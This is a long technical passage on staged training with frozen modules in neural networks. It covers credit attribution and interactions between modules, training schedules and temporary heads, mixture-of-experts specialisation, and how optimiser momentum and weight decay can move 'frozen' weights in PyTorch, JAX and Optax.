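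A designer can reduce the risk in advance by limiting the trainable module's capacity, for example by making it shallow or narrow, or by letting it see only the interface. A linear probe is an extreme case. It can only take weighted sums, so anything more complicated must already have happened in the frozen part. If the limit is too tight, the designer may make the opposite mistake and conclude that a function is absent when it is present in a form the module cannot read. When Wheeler and colleagues replaced the linear probe with the flexible one on a three-class track-counting task, the macro-F1 of the trained larger encoder rose from 0.63 to 0.70.

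A control task measures how much the trainable module can do by itself. The researcher gives each kind of input an arbitrary label and trains the same module to predict it. The frozen part cannot have learned these labels, so a high score means that the trainable module can memorise them. If the module does nearly as well on arbitrary labels as on real ones, its success on the real task is weak evidence about the frozen part. A large gap is better evidence, but a random encoder might also produce one, so both controls are useful.

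### Effects that belong to no single module

The Shapley value removes the dependence on order by averaging, but the average can hide how the modules work together. In all three networks below, training raises the score from 50 to 80 and each module receives 15 points.

| Network | Neither trained | A only | B only | Both | Average credit | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modules overlap | 50 | 70 | 70 | 80 | 15 each | −10 |
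| Modules are independent | 50 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 15 each | 0 |
| Modules need each other | 50 | 50 | 50 | 80 | 15 each | +30 |

The interaction is the part of the gain that the separate effects leave unexplained:

A(both) − A(A only) − A(B only) + A(neither)

The interaction between modules is negative when they duplicate each other's work and positive when they depend on each other. MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, in *Attributing to interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, extend the calculation of interactions to any number of parts, and point out that anyone who leaves interactions unmeasured is assuming they are zero.

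The effect of changing or removing a single part can be misleading. Replacing one word of a long French sentence with an English one hardly affects a language detector, but replacing all the words does. Some language models have backup components that take over a job only when the usual components fail, so removing the backups alone may do no damage. The exclusive-or function outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ. Raising one input from 0 to 1 therefore raises the output if the other input is 0 and lowers it if the other is 1. The average effect over both cases is zero, although the output depends entirely on the two inputs.

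MacLeod and colleagues also suggest a check that takes little compute, which is to disable several parts together and compare the damage with the sum of the damage from disabling each alone. If disabling a module returns it to its untrained state, the overlapping network loses 10 points when either module is disabled, for a sum of 20, but 30 points when both are. The network whose modules depend on each other loses 30 points whether one or both are disabled, so the sum is 60, twice the real loss. A mismatch proves that some parts interact, but when there are many parts it doesn't show which ones. A match is weaker evidence that they don't interact, since positive and negative interactions can cancel out.

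In *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025) estimated Shapley values by disabling many combinations of units in a trained network. They applied the method to digit classifiers with 200 hidden units, all more than 90 per cent accurate, and then removed the 40 units with the largest contributions. Accuracy fell to chance in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, but a network trained without the penalty still classified about half the digits correctly. The penalty had made the networks depend on a few units, whereas without it other units could partly compensate for the loss. Using the same method, they also found redundancy among the experts of a language model.

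### Stopping one layer from learning

In *Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure*, Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe (2025) reversed the usual frozen phase by freezing one layer while the others kept learning, to find out how long that layer needs to keep changing.

The model was a small transformer with four main layers and about 2 million parameters. Its task came from a game in which potions transform stones. Each round has eight stones, arranged like the corners of a cube, and a potion moves a stone along an edge. The model saw examples for some potions and had to work out what a missing pair would do. It first learned to limit its answers to the eight stones in play, out of 108 possible ones. It then learned to find the exact stone within the correct half of the cube, and only later to choose the correct half.

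Saha and colleagues froze one layer at a time, trying freeze points ten passes through the data apart, and compared how long each later skill took to reach 95 per cent accuracy with how long it took in an unfrozen run. Freezing a main layer soon after the model had learned the first skill delayed the others considerably. With such an early freeze, the model often had still not learned to choose the correct half after 1,000 passes. The delay shrank as the freeze came later, and eventually disappeared. Freezing the embedding layer made little difference. They use the term "plasticity window" for the period in which a layer must still be able to change.

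An ordinary frozen phase, in which only layer k trains, can show that changes in k are enough for the model to learn a skill, given the rest of the model. Freezing only k provides different evidence. If the model then learns the skill late or never, the other layers could not easily learn it without further changes in k. Neither result shows that k performs the skill, because k may only need to supply better inputs to the layer that does. If freezing k causes no delay, k may have finished learning its part, or it may never have had one. Disabling k would help to tell these apart. The experiment was also sensitive to training settings, as only about 7 per cent of those tried on this task led the model to learn all three skills, and the freezing results come from three random starts.

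### Removing a module without retraining

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tested dependence by disabling parts of small trained agents that move around a grid. The agents model proposed mechanisms, and Phua does not claim they are conscious. Each has a workspace, a short-term memory with four slots. Some also have a self-model, which produces a summary from the workspace and the agent's intended actions. In these agents, another part uses the summary to estimate how likely the agent's decision is to be right.

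Phua replaced the self-model's output with zeros without retraining any part of the agent. Across 20 trained agents, average task accuracy barely changed, from 88.5 to 88.2 per cent. Phua measured the quality of the confidence estimates by the probability that an agent is more confident about a correct decision than about a wrong one. This probability fell from 0.92 to 0.50, the level of chance.

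Much of this selectivity follows from the wiring, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the self-model handles only confidence. The confidence estimate reads only from the self-model, so with zeros as its input it became nearly constant, at about 0.54. The actions survived because in this experiment they read directly from the workspace. The self-model's summary predicted correct decisions better than a standard statistical compression of the same inputs did, which is better evidence that the self-model had learned something. The confidence estimates also fell to chance when Phua disabled the workspace and left the self-model intact, so the self-model was not enough on its own.

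A second experiment shows how comparing whole systems can lead researchers to credit the wrong module. Phua added random noise to the workspace. Agents without a self-model fell to 75 per cent accuracy when the noise was about 4 per cent as strong as the signal. Agents with a self-model stayed above 80 per cent when the noise was half as strong as the signal, which could suggest that the self-model was filtering it out. But these agents were still robust when Phua switched the self-model off and computed their actions directly from the workspace. Phua therefore warns against crediting the self-model's compression and treats robustness as a property of this whole family of agents.

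The agent may be more robust because the extra training for the self-model also changed the workspace or the action module. To test this, researchers could train the workspace and the action module first, freeze them, and only then train the self-model. With the self-model switched off, this agent would be identical to one that never had a self-model, so any robustness it gained with the self-model on would have to come from the self-model itself.

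## Choosing the order, losses and data of the phases

Freezing every module but one does not decide what that module will learn. Take the scalar network f(g(x)) = vwx again, with the target 6x, and start from w = 2 and v = 1. Here g already doubles its input as the designer intended, and only f is wrong. The same starting weights and the same loss can lead to three different results:

| Schedule | w (in g) | v (in f) |
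|---|---|---|
| Freeze g and train f until the error is zero | 2 | 3 |
| Freeze f and train g until the error is zero, then train f | 6 | 1 |
| Alternate between g and f, one very small step at a time | about 2.77 | about 2.16 |

The second schedule keeps f frozen during g's phase, but g still learns to do all of f's work, so no error is left for f to correct in its own phase. The third schedule gives the same result as joint training. A module trained on the final loss learns to correct whatever error remains at that point, so a module trained early needs its own loss. The designer also has to choose the module's inputs and when to end its phase.

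### Training on correct interface values

These choices are easiest when the designer knows the correct value at every interface, because each module can then have its own loss and the modules can be trained in any order. Castillo-Bolado, Guerra-Artal and Hernandez-Tejera (2019), in *Modularity as a Means for Complexity Management in Neural Networks Learning*, had this data for a network that sorts lists of digits. Some of its modules move one of two pointers along the list, another swaps the digits at the pointers, and a control module picks the operation to run at each step. An ordinary sorting algorithm supplied the correct input and output for every operation and the correct operation for every step.

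In the assembled network, however, each module takes another module's output as its input, and that output is rarely exactly 0 or 1. The researchers therefore shifted the training inputs by random amounts of up to 0.4. They also ended an operation's phase only when its error rate was below 1 per cent and fewer than 1 per cent of its output values were more than 0.1 away from the correct ones. As a result, a finished module's outputs were nearly always well within the range of error that the other modules were trained to handle.

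Even when trained one after another, the modules finished training orders of magnitude sooner than the same network trained jointly. But the joint network performed better on lists longer than any in the training data. Castillo-Bolado and colleagues suspect that the added noise and the strict output requirement hindered the separate modules. Raising the learning rate fivefold more than halved the modules' training time and slightly improved their performance on longer lists.

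Alternatively, the later module can train on the actual outputs of the frozen earlier one, as in the sequential schedule of Koh and colleagues. Adapting to the earlier module's mistakes may improve the answers, but some of what the later module learns is then useful only with that earlier module.

### Upstream first, with a temporary head

Often nobody has labels for the interface. An upstream module can then train with a temporary head, a small network that turns the module's output into an answer and so provides a loss before the rest of the network exists. Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2023), in *Module-wise Training of Neural Networks via the Minimizing Movement Scheme*, set out the general form. Write T₁, …, T_K for the modules, Fₖ for the head of module k, and h = Gₖ₋₁(x) for what the earlier, frozen modules make of the input x. Phase k then solves

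(Tₖ, Fₖ) = argmin over T, F of Σₓ ℓ(F(T(h)), y)

where ℓ measures the difference between the head's answer and the correct label y. As a procedure:

1. Attach a head to the first module and train the two together on the labels.
2. Freeze the module and set its head aside.
3. Run the training inputs through the frozen module, and train the second module with a new head on the results.
4. Repeat for the remaining modules, and keep the last head as the network's output layer.

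Training needs to hold only one module in memory at a time, so engineers have used the method on mobile devices. But adding modules often stops helping after a certain depth, and can lower accuracy. This happens because the loss rewards each early module for separating the classes as well as possible immediately, but not for keeping information that only a deeper network could use. For example, if a shallow first module can separate most cats from dogs by fur colour, it may discard the ear shape that a later module would need for the difficult cases. If the first module gives a cat and a dog the same output, no later module can tell them apart.

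Karkar and colleagues' remedy is to penalise each module for changing its input:

(Tₖ, Fₖ) = argmin over T, F of Σₓ [ ℓ(F(T(h)), y) + (1/2τ)‖T(h) − h‖² ]

The penalty requires a module's input and output to have the same size, and a smaller τ makes it stronger. For example, suppose two images of the same class are represented by single numbers, h = 0 and h = 0.4, and the task loss is the squared distance from 1. Without the penalty, the best module moves both images to 1, erasing the difference between them. With τ = 0.5, the best module moves each image halfway to 1, giving 0.5 and 0.7. A second module moves them to 0.75 and 0.85. The images still approach the target, but more gradually, and later modules can tell them apart.

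The penalty is called a transport regulariser because it makes each module move the data no more than necessary. Karkar and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, a module trained this way is an optimal transport map, meaning that no other map from its input distribution to its output distribution has a lower total squared displacement.

In practice, the penalty did little for modules trained strictly in sequence. The researchers trained ten small modules to recognise 100 kinds of object, with different numbers of training images, and recorded the accuracy at whichever depth worked best. ("Multi-lap" training is an alternating schedule, described below.)

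| Training images | Sequential | Sequential with penalty | Multi-lap | Multi-lap with penalty | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 68.74 | 68.79 | 69.48 | 69.95 | 75.85 |
| 25,000 | 60.48 | 60.59 | 61.33 | 61.71 | 65.36 |
| 12,500 | 51.64 | 51.74 | 51.30 | 51.89 | 52.39 |
| 5,000 | 36.37 | 36.40 | 33.68 | 34.61 | 36.38 |

The penalty improved sequential training by at most 0.1 percentage points, well within the variation between runs. It was more useful on another image collection, of which the researchers used only 2 per cent. There, it prevented a sharp fall in accuracy in the later modules.

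A temporary head that has to predict the network's final answer also makes attribution harder, because it trains the first module to do as much of the whole task as that module can. The schedule itself therefore encourages representation leakage, and freezing the module afterwards makes the leakage permanent. A designer who wants the first module to do only perception should give its head a perception task, even a rough one, such as naming the objects in a picture. The head should also be small, because a large one may do the work in place of the module.

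### Why one method discards the head, freezes the layers and then releases them

*Staged Depth Training* combines temporary heads with a final joint phase. Its networks map a position, and sometimes a time, to a physical quantity such as temperature. The loss measures how badly the output violates the relevant equation and its boundary conditions. In the main experiments, the method first trains a three-layer network with a head. It then copies these three layers into a six-layer network as a frozen prefix and trains the three new layers with a new head. Finally, it unfreezes the prefix and trains all six layers together.

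The old head has to be removed because it was trained on the output of the third layer. In the deeper network, the head receives the output of the sixth layer, which represents something different. Keeping the old head would also carry over a finished, probably poor, solution to the equation, whereas the new layers should build on a useful description of the input.

Freezing the prefix protects it from the large gradients that the new, randomly initialized layers produce at first. It also keeps the new layers' inputs fixed, which matters more than usual here because the equations contain rates of change, such as how quickly temperature varies with position. By the chain rule, those rates depend on both the prefix's outputs and how those outputs vary with position. If the prefix kept changing, the new layers would in effect be trained on a different equation at every step.

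The final joint phase then lets the prefix, which learned to suit a shallow network, adapt to the deeper one.

The experiments tested the freeze on two physical problems with two network designs. Copying the trained prefix without freezing it did at least as well as ordinary joint training in all four cases. Freezing it during the second phase lowered the error by a further 9 to 25 per cent. Restarting the optimiser at the same points, with no copied prefix, helped in two cases and hurt in the other two. However, the unfrozen version used a schedule tuned for the frozen one, and each result comes from a single random start.

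In 40 of 59 comparisons on 20 standard problems, the full method had an error at least 5 per cent lower than joint training. In the other 19, its error was within 5 per cent of joint training's. These figures also come from single starts, and each method's result is the best of 30 settings, chosen by the same error measure that the paper reports.

A module may be useful even if it scores badly with its temporary head. On a heat-flow problem, a three-layer network finished its first phase with a relative error of 1.26, worse than the error of 1 that an output of zero everywhere would give. Yet the six-layer network built on those three layers reached an error of 0.017, compared with 0.046 for joint training. The score depends on both the module and the head, so a bad score may mean only that the head could not use what the module had learned.

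This also makes it hard to know when to stop each phase. *Staged Depth Training* avoids the problem by giving each phase a share of a fixed number of updates and searching for the shares that give the best final result. Karkar and colleagues train each module for a set number of passes through the data, with more passes for later modules. Both rules are practical, but unlike the rule for the list-sorting modules, neither checks whether a module has learned its job.

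### Alternating phases

In the schedules so far, each module trains in one phase and then stays frozen until the whole network trains. An alternating schedule trains each module several times. Karkar and colleagues' multi-lap version trains each module briefly, from first to last, then repeats. In the experiment with ten modules, it made five laps and gave each module a fifth of its usual training per lap, so the total was unchanged. As the table above shows, this helped with all 50,000 images but hurt with 5,000.

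This schedule avoids the result in the third row of the scalar table because each module keeps its own head. The first module trains again on the second lap, but no gradient from the second module reaches it, so it does not learn to correct the second module's errors. Each module adapts to the latest outputs of the modules before it and is unaffected by those after it.

Since only one module changes at a time, the credit can still be added up. If A₀, A₁, …, A_N are the network's scores before training and after each phase, then

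A_N − A₀ = (A₁ − A₀) + (A₂ − A₁) + … + (A_N − A_{N−1})

and adding the terms for all of a module's phases gives its share of the total. But the shares still depend on the order of the phases, and alternation adds another problem. When an early module improves on the second lap, its output changes, and the later modules have not yet adapted. The full network's score may fall during that phase and recover during the next, so the early module gets the blame for the drop and a later one gets the credit for the recovery. Short phases make this kind of accounting harder to interpret, and many of them in a row start to resemble joint training if the modules share a loss.

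Alternation makes most sense when each of two modules depends on the other's progress, like the predictor and the move chooser in Glasmachers's simulated robot. In a world too large to explore with random moves, an alternating schedule could train the predictor on the current chooser's moves, then freeze it while training the chooser, and repeat. The predictor would still learn only from the observed effects of moves, so its function would stay clearly defined.

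### Specialists first, then the router

When specialist modules work side by side instead of in a chain, and a router selects which of them handles each input, the specialists should be trained before the router. If they all start as identical copies, the router's selection doesn't change the output, so the loss can't train it to select one over another. If they start with random differences and train together with the router, chance events early in training determine which module learns to handle which inputs.

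AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, applied this order to language models. Their method, MiCRo, starts from a pretrained model and makes four copies of every layer. The copies form four experts, named language, logic, social and world after the functions of four networks in the human brain. At each layer, a small router sends each token to one expert. Training has three stages:

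| Stage | What trains | Data | How tokens reach experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The four experts | 3,055 examples with a label for every token | By label |
| 2 | Only the routers | The same examples | The router mixes its two preferred experts |
| 3 | Everything | 939,000 general instruction examples | The router picks one expert |

The researchers built the small dataset from 19 existing collections, taking about 1,000 examples each for logic, social reasoning and world knowledge. Where an example had no worked reasoning, OpenAI's o1 model wrote it out step by step. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, then assigned each phrase of the reasoning to one of the four experts, and every token in the phrase took that label. One answer can therefore train several experts. In a solution to a word problem, for example, the arithmetic might go to the logic expert, while a remark about what someone wants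 might go to the social expert.

All three stages use the usual language-modeling loss, next-token prediction error. This loss doesn't define logic or social reasoning, so the experts come to differ in stage 1 only because the labels route different tokens to them. The experts are still not fully isolated. A token's prediction also depends on earlier tokens, which other experts may have processed in lower layers, so its gradient can reach those experts too. Stage 2 is the only strict frozen phase, and it trains the router to choose among experts that already differ. AlKhamissi and colleagues found that mixing the router's two preferred experts worked better at this stage than picking one.

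They applied the method to five models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters, then disabled experts after stage 3. In the main tests, on models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, removing the logic expert greatly reduced accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. Removing the social expert slightly improved accuracy on both, which suggests that the router sometimes sent mathematical tokens to an expert that handled them badly. Removing the language expert severely reduced performance on most tests, whatever the subject. On broader tests, some groups of questions depended mainly on one expert, while others depended on several.

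Stage 3 used about 300 times as many examples as the small dataset contains, with nothing frozen and no labels to keep the experts specialised. To check whether the specialisation lasted, AlKhamissi and colleagues saved copies of the 1-billion-parameter model throughout the stage and recorded which experts each copy chose for tokens in test questions on the four subjects. The routing barely changed. The router's choices also agreed with some human judgements not used in training. Across 1,000 short sentences, the probability of choosing the social expert had a correlation of 0.7 with people's ratings of how much each sentence was about mental states.

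Stable routing is weaker evidence than the ablations, because an expert can keep receiving the same tokens but change what it does with them. The evidence about routing over time also comes from only one of the five models.

Other results were mixed. The researchers used tests from neuroscience that locate functions in the brain by comparing responses to two contrasting sets of sentences or problems. The test for demanding reasoning picked out the logic expert, as they had hoped. The language test picked out the language expert in early layers but the world expert in later ones. The test for reasoning about other minds only weakly picked out the social expert, possibly because it had just 10 pairs of items, compared with 240 for the language test.

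Whether the same schedule and labels produce clear specialists also depends on the architecture. In a more common design that uses fewer resources, the experts share the attention part of each layer, which combines information from different tokens, and each has its own copy of the rest. With the same three stages, a 1-billion-parameter model of this kind specialised as intended, but versions with 1.7 billion and 3 billion parameters did not. Two smaller models specialised partly and often used the language expert instead of the intended one.

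Staged training improved MiCRo's accuracy on GSM8K. The 1-billion-parameter model scored 34.7 per cent, while a model with the same four-way architecture and data but no staged training scored 30.5 per cent. An ordinary undivided model scored 36.8 per cent, so the stages recovered most of the accuracy lost by dividing the model into experts.

### What attribution is worth after everything is unfrozen

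Once every parameter can change, freezing no longer shows which module holds the new learning. In MiCRo, the first two stages use less than 1 per cent of the training examples, and anything the model learned from the rest could be in any expert. Showing that the model depends on an expert, or that the expert does a particular job, therefore requires testing the finished model.

The early stages are still somewhat useful because they let the researchers predict, before any test, which expert would do which job. But with EMO, Wang and colleagues had to find the relevant experts afterwards. A prediction that could have failed is better evidence than a label chosen to fit the results. When disabling the logic expert makes the model worse at mathematics and disabling the social expert does not, stage 1 most likely started a division of labour that stage 3 kept.

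Swapping the logic and social labels in stage 1 and repeating all three stages would be a more direct test. The two experts begin as identical copies, so if the labels determined their functions, the functions should swap too. Researchers could also put an expert's weights from the end of stage 2 back into the finished model. A large drop in accuracy would mean that stage 3 had changed the expert in ways the model now relies on, although part of the drop might come from a poor fit with the other retrained modules. A designer who needs stronger attribution can keep the experts frozen in the last stage, or unfreeze them gradually and test after each step.

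Those tests are necessary because modules that look equally good when frozen can behave very differently once they are released. Li (2026), in *THEIA*, trained a network to judge logical statements in which some facts are unknown. For one experiment, a step module gives a verdict of true, false or unknown, and a small transition module adds the verdict, coded as a number, to a running total that wraps round after three. The schedule has three phases:

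1. Train the step module on 2 million single statements until it is at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If it stops making progress too early, restart from new random weights.
2. Freeze it, and train the transition module on correct running totals until it knows all nine possible additions.
3. Unfreeze both, and train them together on chains of five statements, rounding each running total to one of its three possible values before passing it on.

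Li trained five designs of step module on the same schedule. THEIA's module has separate parts for arithmetic, comparison, sets and logic. The plain networks have no such divisions, and the residual network adds shortcuts that let signals skip layers. All figures are percentages, averaged over five random starts (four for the residual network).

| Step module | Parameters | Single statements, after phase 1 | Chains of 5, after phase 3 | Chains of 500, after phase 3 |
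|---|---|---|---|---|
| THEIA | 1.51 million | 99.94 | 99.97 | 99.96 |
| Small plain network | 0.80 million | 99.91 | 80.44 | 33.58 |
| Larger plain network | 2.75 million | 99.90 | 76.88 | 33.35 |
| Residual network | 2.85 million | 99.91 | 99.76 | 82.83 |
| Transformer | 3.58 million | 99.92 | 99.99 | 99.24 |

After phase 1, the five designs differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. If a step module is right 99.9 per cent of the time and the additions are perfect, about 99.5 per cent of five-statement chains should be correct. After phase 3, the plain networks got only 77 to 80 per cent of these chains right, even though they had just trained on chains of that length. On chains of 500, they were no better than guessing. Li attributes this to the plain networks' step modules losing accuracy during the joint phase. The larger plain network has more parameters than THEIA's step module, so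 a lack of capacity does not explain the failure.

Unfreezing seems to have made THEIA's step module more accurate during phase 3. At the phase 1 error rate of 0.06 per cent per statement, about a quarter of the chains of 500 would contain at least one mistake, yet the finished network got 99.96 per cent of them right. In both cases, the module changed after its phase 1 test, and only repeating the single-statement test after phase 3 would show how accurate it is in the finished network.

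## Enforcing a freeze in gradients, optimiser and stored state

Crediting a module with what the network learned during that module's training phase assumes that the other modules did not change. Marking them as frozen in code does not guarantee this. An optimiser can keep changing a weight whose gradient is zero, and some layers update stored averages whenever data passes through them, even without gradients. Programmers also make the opposite mistake of cutting off the training signal to the module that was supposed to learn.

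PyTorch and JAX, two widely used libraries for training neural networks, treat frozen parameters differently enough that a habit that is safe in one can cause a fault in the other. JAX users usually take their optimisers from a companion library, Optax.

### Freezing a module without cutting the path through it

In y = f(g(x)), with z = g(x), joint training uses the gradient already given for g's parameters θ and a second one for f's parameters φ:

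∂L/∂θ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂f/∂z) · (∂g/∂θ)

∂L/∂φ = (∂L/∂y) · (∂f/∂φ)

Suppose f is frozen and g is training. Training does not need ∂L/∂φ, because φ stays fixed. But ∂L/∂θ includes the factor ∂f/∂z, which is needed to work out which changes to z would lower the loss. A stop-gradient on f's output makes y a constant during backpropagation, so ∂L/∂θ becomes zero and g learns nothing.

In PyTorch, each parameter has a flag, `requires_grad`, that controls whether the library computes a gradient for it. This is the correct way to train g through a frozen f:

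```python
f.requires_grad_(False)               # f keeps its weights
loss = loss_fn(f(g(x)), target)
loss.backward()                       # g gets its gradient through f
```

This version also leaves f unchanged, but g gets no signal:

```python
loss = loss_fn(f(g(x)).detach(), target)
```

For example, the scalar network f(g(x)) = vwx outputs 2 when w = 2, v = 1 and x = 1. With a target of 6, the squared error is 16.

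| Change to the code | Gradient for w (in g) | Gradient for v (in f) |
|---|---|---|
| No change | −8 | −16 |
| Freeze f's parameters | −8 | absent |
| Detach f's output | absent | absent |
| Detach g's output | absent | −16 |

If f's output is detached and the loss has no other term, PyTorch raises an error because nothing in the loss requires a gradient. If another term in the loss depends on a trainable part through a different path, the script runs without an error and the mistake is much harder to notice.

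PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* recommends `requires_grad_(False)` for freezing, and explains that the library does not record computations that use the frozen parameters. This is true of a frozen module at the input end of a network. If the module's input comes from a trainable module, PyTorch still records the computation because that input requires a gradient, and gradients can pass back through the frozen module to the trainable one.

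There are two common ways to cut the path. As PyTorch's *torch.Tensor.detach* explains, `detach()` returns a copy of the reference to a set of values, cut off from the record that backpropagation follows. A no-gradient block switches off the recording of everything inside it. According to PyTorch's *Source code for torch.autograd.grad_mode*, the results of such a block need no gradient even when its inputs do, and the block saves memory. It is therefore a good choice when g is the frozen module and f is training:

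```python
with torch.no_grad():
    z = g(x)
loss = loss_fn(f(z), target)
```

A stop-gradient is safe only if nothing before it has to learn from the loss it blocks. It also has to block every path the gradient can take. If f reads g's output and also reads one of g's inner layers through a shortcut, detaching only the output still lets f's loss reach g through the shortcut. A stop-gradient does not freeze anything by itself. In the "modular" regime for robot navigation, for example, perception kept learning behind its stop-gradient.

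JAX has no such flag on its parameters. The programmer chooses which arguments to differentiate:

```python
def loss(g_params, f_params, x, target):
    z = g(g_params, x)
    return loss_fn(f(f_params, z), target)

grads = jax.grad(loss, argnums=0)(g_params, f_params, x, target)
```

Here `argnums=0` requests gradients for g's parameters only, and the calculation still passes through f. JAX also has an explicit stop-gradient, `jax.lax.stop_gradient`. Wrapping `f_params` in it blocks f's gradient but still lets gradients reach g, while wrapping f's output blocks the gradient to g as well.

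### Two systems that learn through frozen parts

*ZeroMAG* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) depends on this distinction. It extends a frozen model of EEG, the electrical activity of the brain, to use other signals such as eye movements. A small adapter sits between the model's frozen encoder and its frozen prediction head. In the first training stage, a decoder learns to turn a compact code into the adapter's weights. In the second, the decoder stays frozen while a generator learns to produce the code from unlabelled recordings.

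Part of the generator's loss compares two sets of predictions, one made with the generated adapter and one with a reference adapter that the researchers fitted using labels. To reach the generator, the signal from this comparison has to travel back through the prediction head, the adapter and the decoder. Write p for the predictions, ω for the adapter's weights, d for the decoder, u for the code and θ for the generator's parameters. For this part of the loss, J, the chain rule gives

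∂J/∂θ = (∂J/∂p) · (∂p/∂ω) · (∂d/∂u) · (∂u/∂θ)

The decoder contributes its input Jacobian ∂d/∂u, the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. Wang and colleagues note that "frozen parameters do not imply a zero input Jacobian", and that detaching the generated weights would remove the supervision that passes through the decoder instead of just freezing the decoder. Doing so would probably raise no error, because the generator also has a loss that does not pass through the decoder. The reference adapter's predictions are safe to detach because they are fixed targets.

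*Task Adaptation Through Guidance in Frozen Feature Upsampling* (Wang, 2026) includes both arrangements in a single experiment. A small trainable adapter changes a coarse grid of image features, which a frozen upsampler then turns into a fine grid. The upsampler computes how much each coarse cell should contribute to each fine cell, then mixes the features in those proportions. In the ordinary version, the adapted features determine both the proportions and the values mixed, so gradients reach the adapter through the upsampler by two routes.

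In the control version, the upsampler computes the proportions from the original features, inside a no-gradient block. The block is harmless because nothing trainable comes before those features. But this control also changes what the network computes, since the proportions no longer respond to the adapter. Wang therefore treats any difference between the versions as the joint effect of the changed computation and the changed course of training. Isolating the gradient's effect would require computing the proportions from the adapted features and then detaching them.

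### Why a weight can move at zero gradient

The optimiser state carries information about past gradients into later steps. A PyTorch forum user encountered this while training three feature extractors in turn (*Weights are updating even when gradients are zero*). While the second trained, the first had zero gradients but its weights kept changing. The third, which had not yet trained, did not change. Bartosz Ludwiczuk suggested momentum as the cause, and the user accepted the explanation. It fits the pattern, because only an extractor that has already trained has past gradients that could keep changing its weights.

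An optimiser with momentum keeps a running total of gradients. At each step it reduces the total by a fixed fraction, adds the new gradient and moves the weight in proportion to the result. With the usual setting of 0.9, the weight keeps moving after its gradient stops, and each step is nine-tenths of the one before. These steps add up to 9 times the last step before the gradient stopped (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … = 9).

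Adam, one of the most common optimisers, keeps two running averages for each weight: m for the gradient and s for its square. With learning rate γ, and leaving out a small constant and a start-up correction that hardly matter after many steps, its rule is

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁) · gradient

s ← β₂s + (1 − β₂) · gradient²

weight ← weight − γ · m/√s

The usual settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. After a long run of steady gradients of size G, m is G and √s is also G, so every step has size γ. Now let the gradient drop to zero. After k more steps, m has shrunk to 0.9ᵏG and √s to 0.999^(k/2)G, which makes the size of step k

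γ · (0.9/√0.999)ᵏ ≈ γ · 0.9005ᵏ

These steps add up to about 9.05γ. At a learning rate of 0.001, the "frozen" weight moves by about 0.009, and nine-tenths of that movement happens in the first 22 steps. This can be a noticeable change, because many weights in large networks are only a few hundredths in size.

Since G cancels out, a weight with tiny gradients drifts as far as one with huge gradients, provided both gradients were steady. If the gradients kept changing sign, m is small and the weight drifts less. The drift can be much larger if the gradient was close to zero for a long time and then steady for just the last ten steps before the freeze. In that case m has reached 0.65G but √s only 0.10G, and the weight drifts by about 59 learning rates. The drift scales with the new phase's learning rate, so starting that phase with a high rate makes it worse.

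Weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero to discourage large values, has an effect that does not fade. In the algorithm given in PyTorch's *AdamW*, each step multiplies the weight by 1 − γλ, where λ is the decay setting, and then makes an Adam update. At zero gradient, and ignoring the drift from m, a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 0.1 leave

(1 − 0.001 × 0.1)^10,000 = 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.37

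of the weight after 10,000 steps. With PyTorch's default decay of 0.01, about 90 per cent remains.

These figures depend on the library. MosaicML's *Source code for composer.optim.decoupled_weight_decay* describes a version of AdamW that does not multiply the decay by the learning rate. In that version, a setting of 0.1 would remove a tenth of each weight at every step, so MosaicML lowers the default to 0.00001. Plain Adam's decay option instead adds λ times the weight to the gradient before updating m and s. Once the earlier, larger gradients contribute little to s, dividing by √s turns even this small term into a step of roughly γ.

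### Absent gradients and separate optimisers

According to *torch.optim.Optimizer.zero_grad*, PyTorch's optimisers take a step when a parameter's gradient is zero but skip the parameter when its gradient is `None`. By default, `zero_grad()` now sets gradients to `None`. A parameter with `requires_grad` off gets no new gradient, so after that call the optimiser skips it and applies neither momentum nor weight decay.

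A script can easily produce zero gradients anyway, either by calling `zero_grad(set_to_none=False)` or by multiplying an unwanted loss by zero, which still sends a zero gradient to every parameter that the loss depends on. Masks that block gradients according to the data have the same effect. The timing of the freeze also matters, because `requires_grad_(False)` does not delete a stored gradient. If a script freezes f after `backward()` and then calls `step()`, the optimiser still applies the old gradient.

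The simplest protection is to create a new optimiser for each phase and give it only the parameters that should train:

```python
f.requires_grad_(False)
g.requires_grad_(True)
opt = torch.optim.AdamW(g.parameters(), lr=1e-3)
```

This optimiser cannot move f, whatever gradients f may have. Turning off `requires_grad` as well avoids computing gradients for f that nothing will use.

A script that must keep one optimiser for the whole run can divide the parameters into groups, each with its own learning rate and weight decay. Under PyTorch's AdamW, a learning rate of zero stops a group from moving, because the rate multiplies both the decay and the Adam update. But a learning-rate scheduler may raise the rate again. If f still gets gradients, AdamW's running averages for f keep changing during the freeze and will affect its first steps afterwards.

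Old averages cause trouble even if the optimiser skips f completely. In an alternating schedule, f may return to training with the averages it had when its last phase ended. If those averages reflect a steady gradient of G and the gradient in the new phase is −G, Adam keeps moving the weight in the old direction for the first six steps, by about 2.4 learning rates in total. That movement results from an earlier phase's data and loss, but anyone comparing scores before and after the new phase would attribute it to the new phase.

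A new optimiser avoids this, but its first updates are rougher. With empty averages and the start-up correction, Adam's first step has size γ for every weight whose gradient is well above the small constant, even if that gradient is mostly noise. A brief warm-up, in which the learning rate rises from near zero, reduces the damage. Resetting can also raise or lower accuracy, as it did in the physics experiments of *Staged Depth Training*, so a fair comparison with joint training needs a control that resets its optimiser at the same points.

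### The same freeze in Optax

If no gradient flows from the loss to a parameter, for example because of a stop-gradient, JAX returns an array of zeros as that parameter's gradient. AdamW treats this like any other zero gradient, so a stop-gradient around f's parameters does not keep them fixed if the optimiser also holds them.

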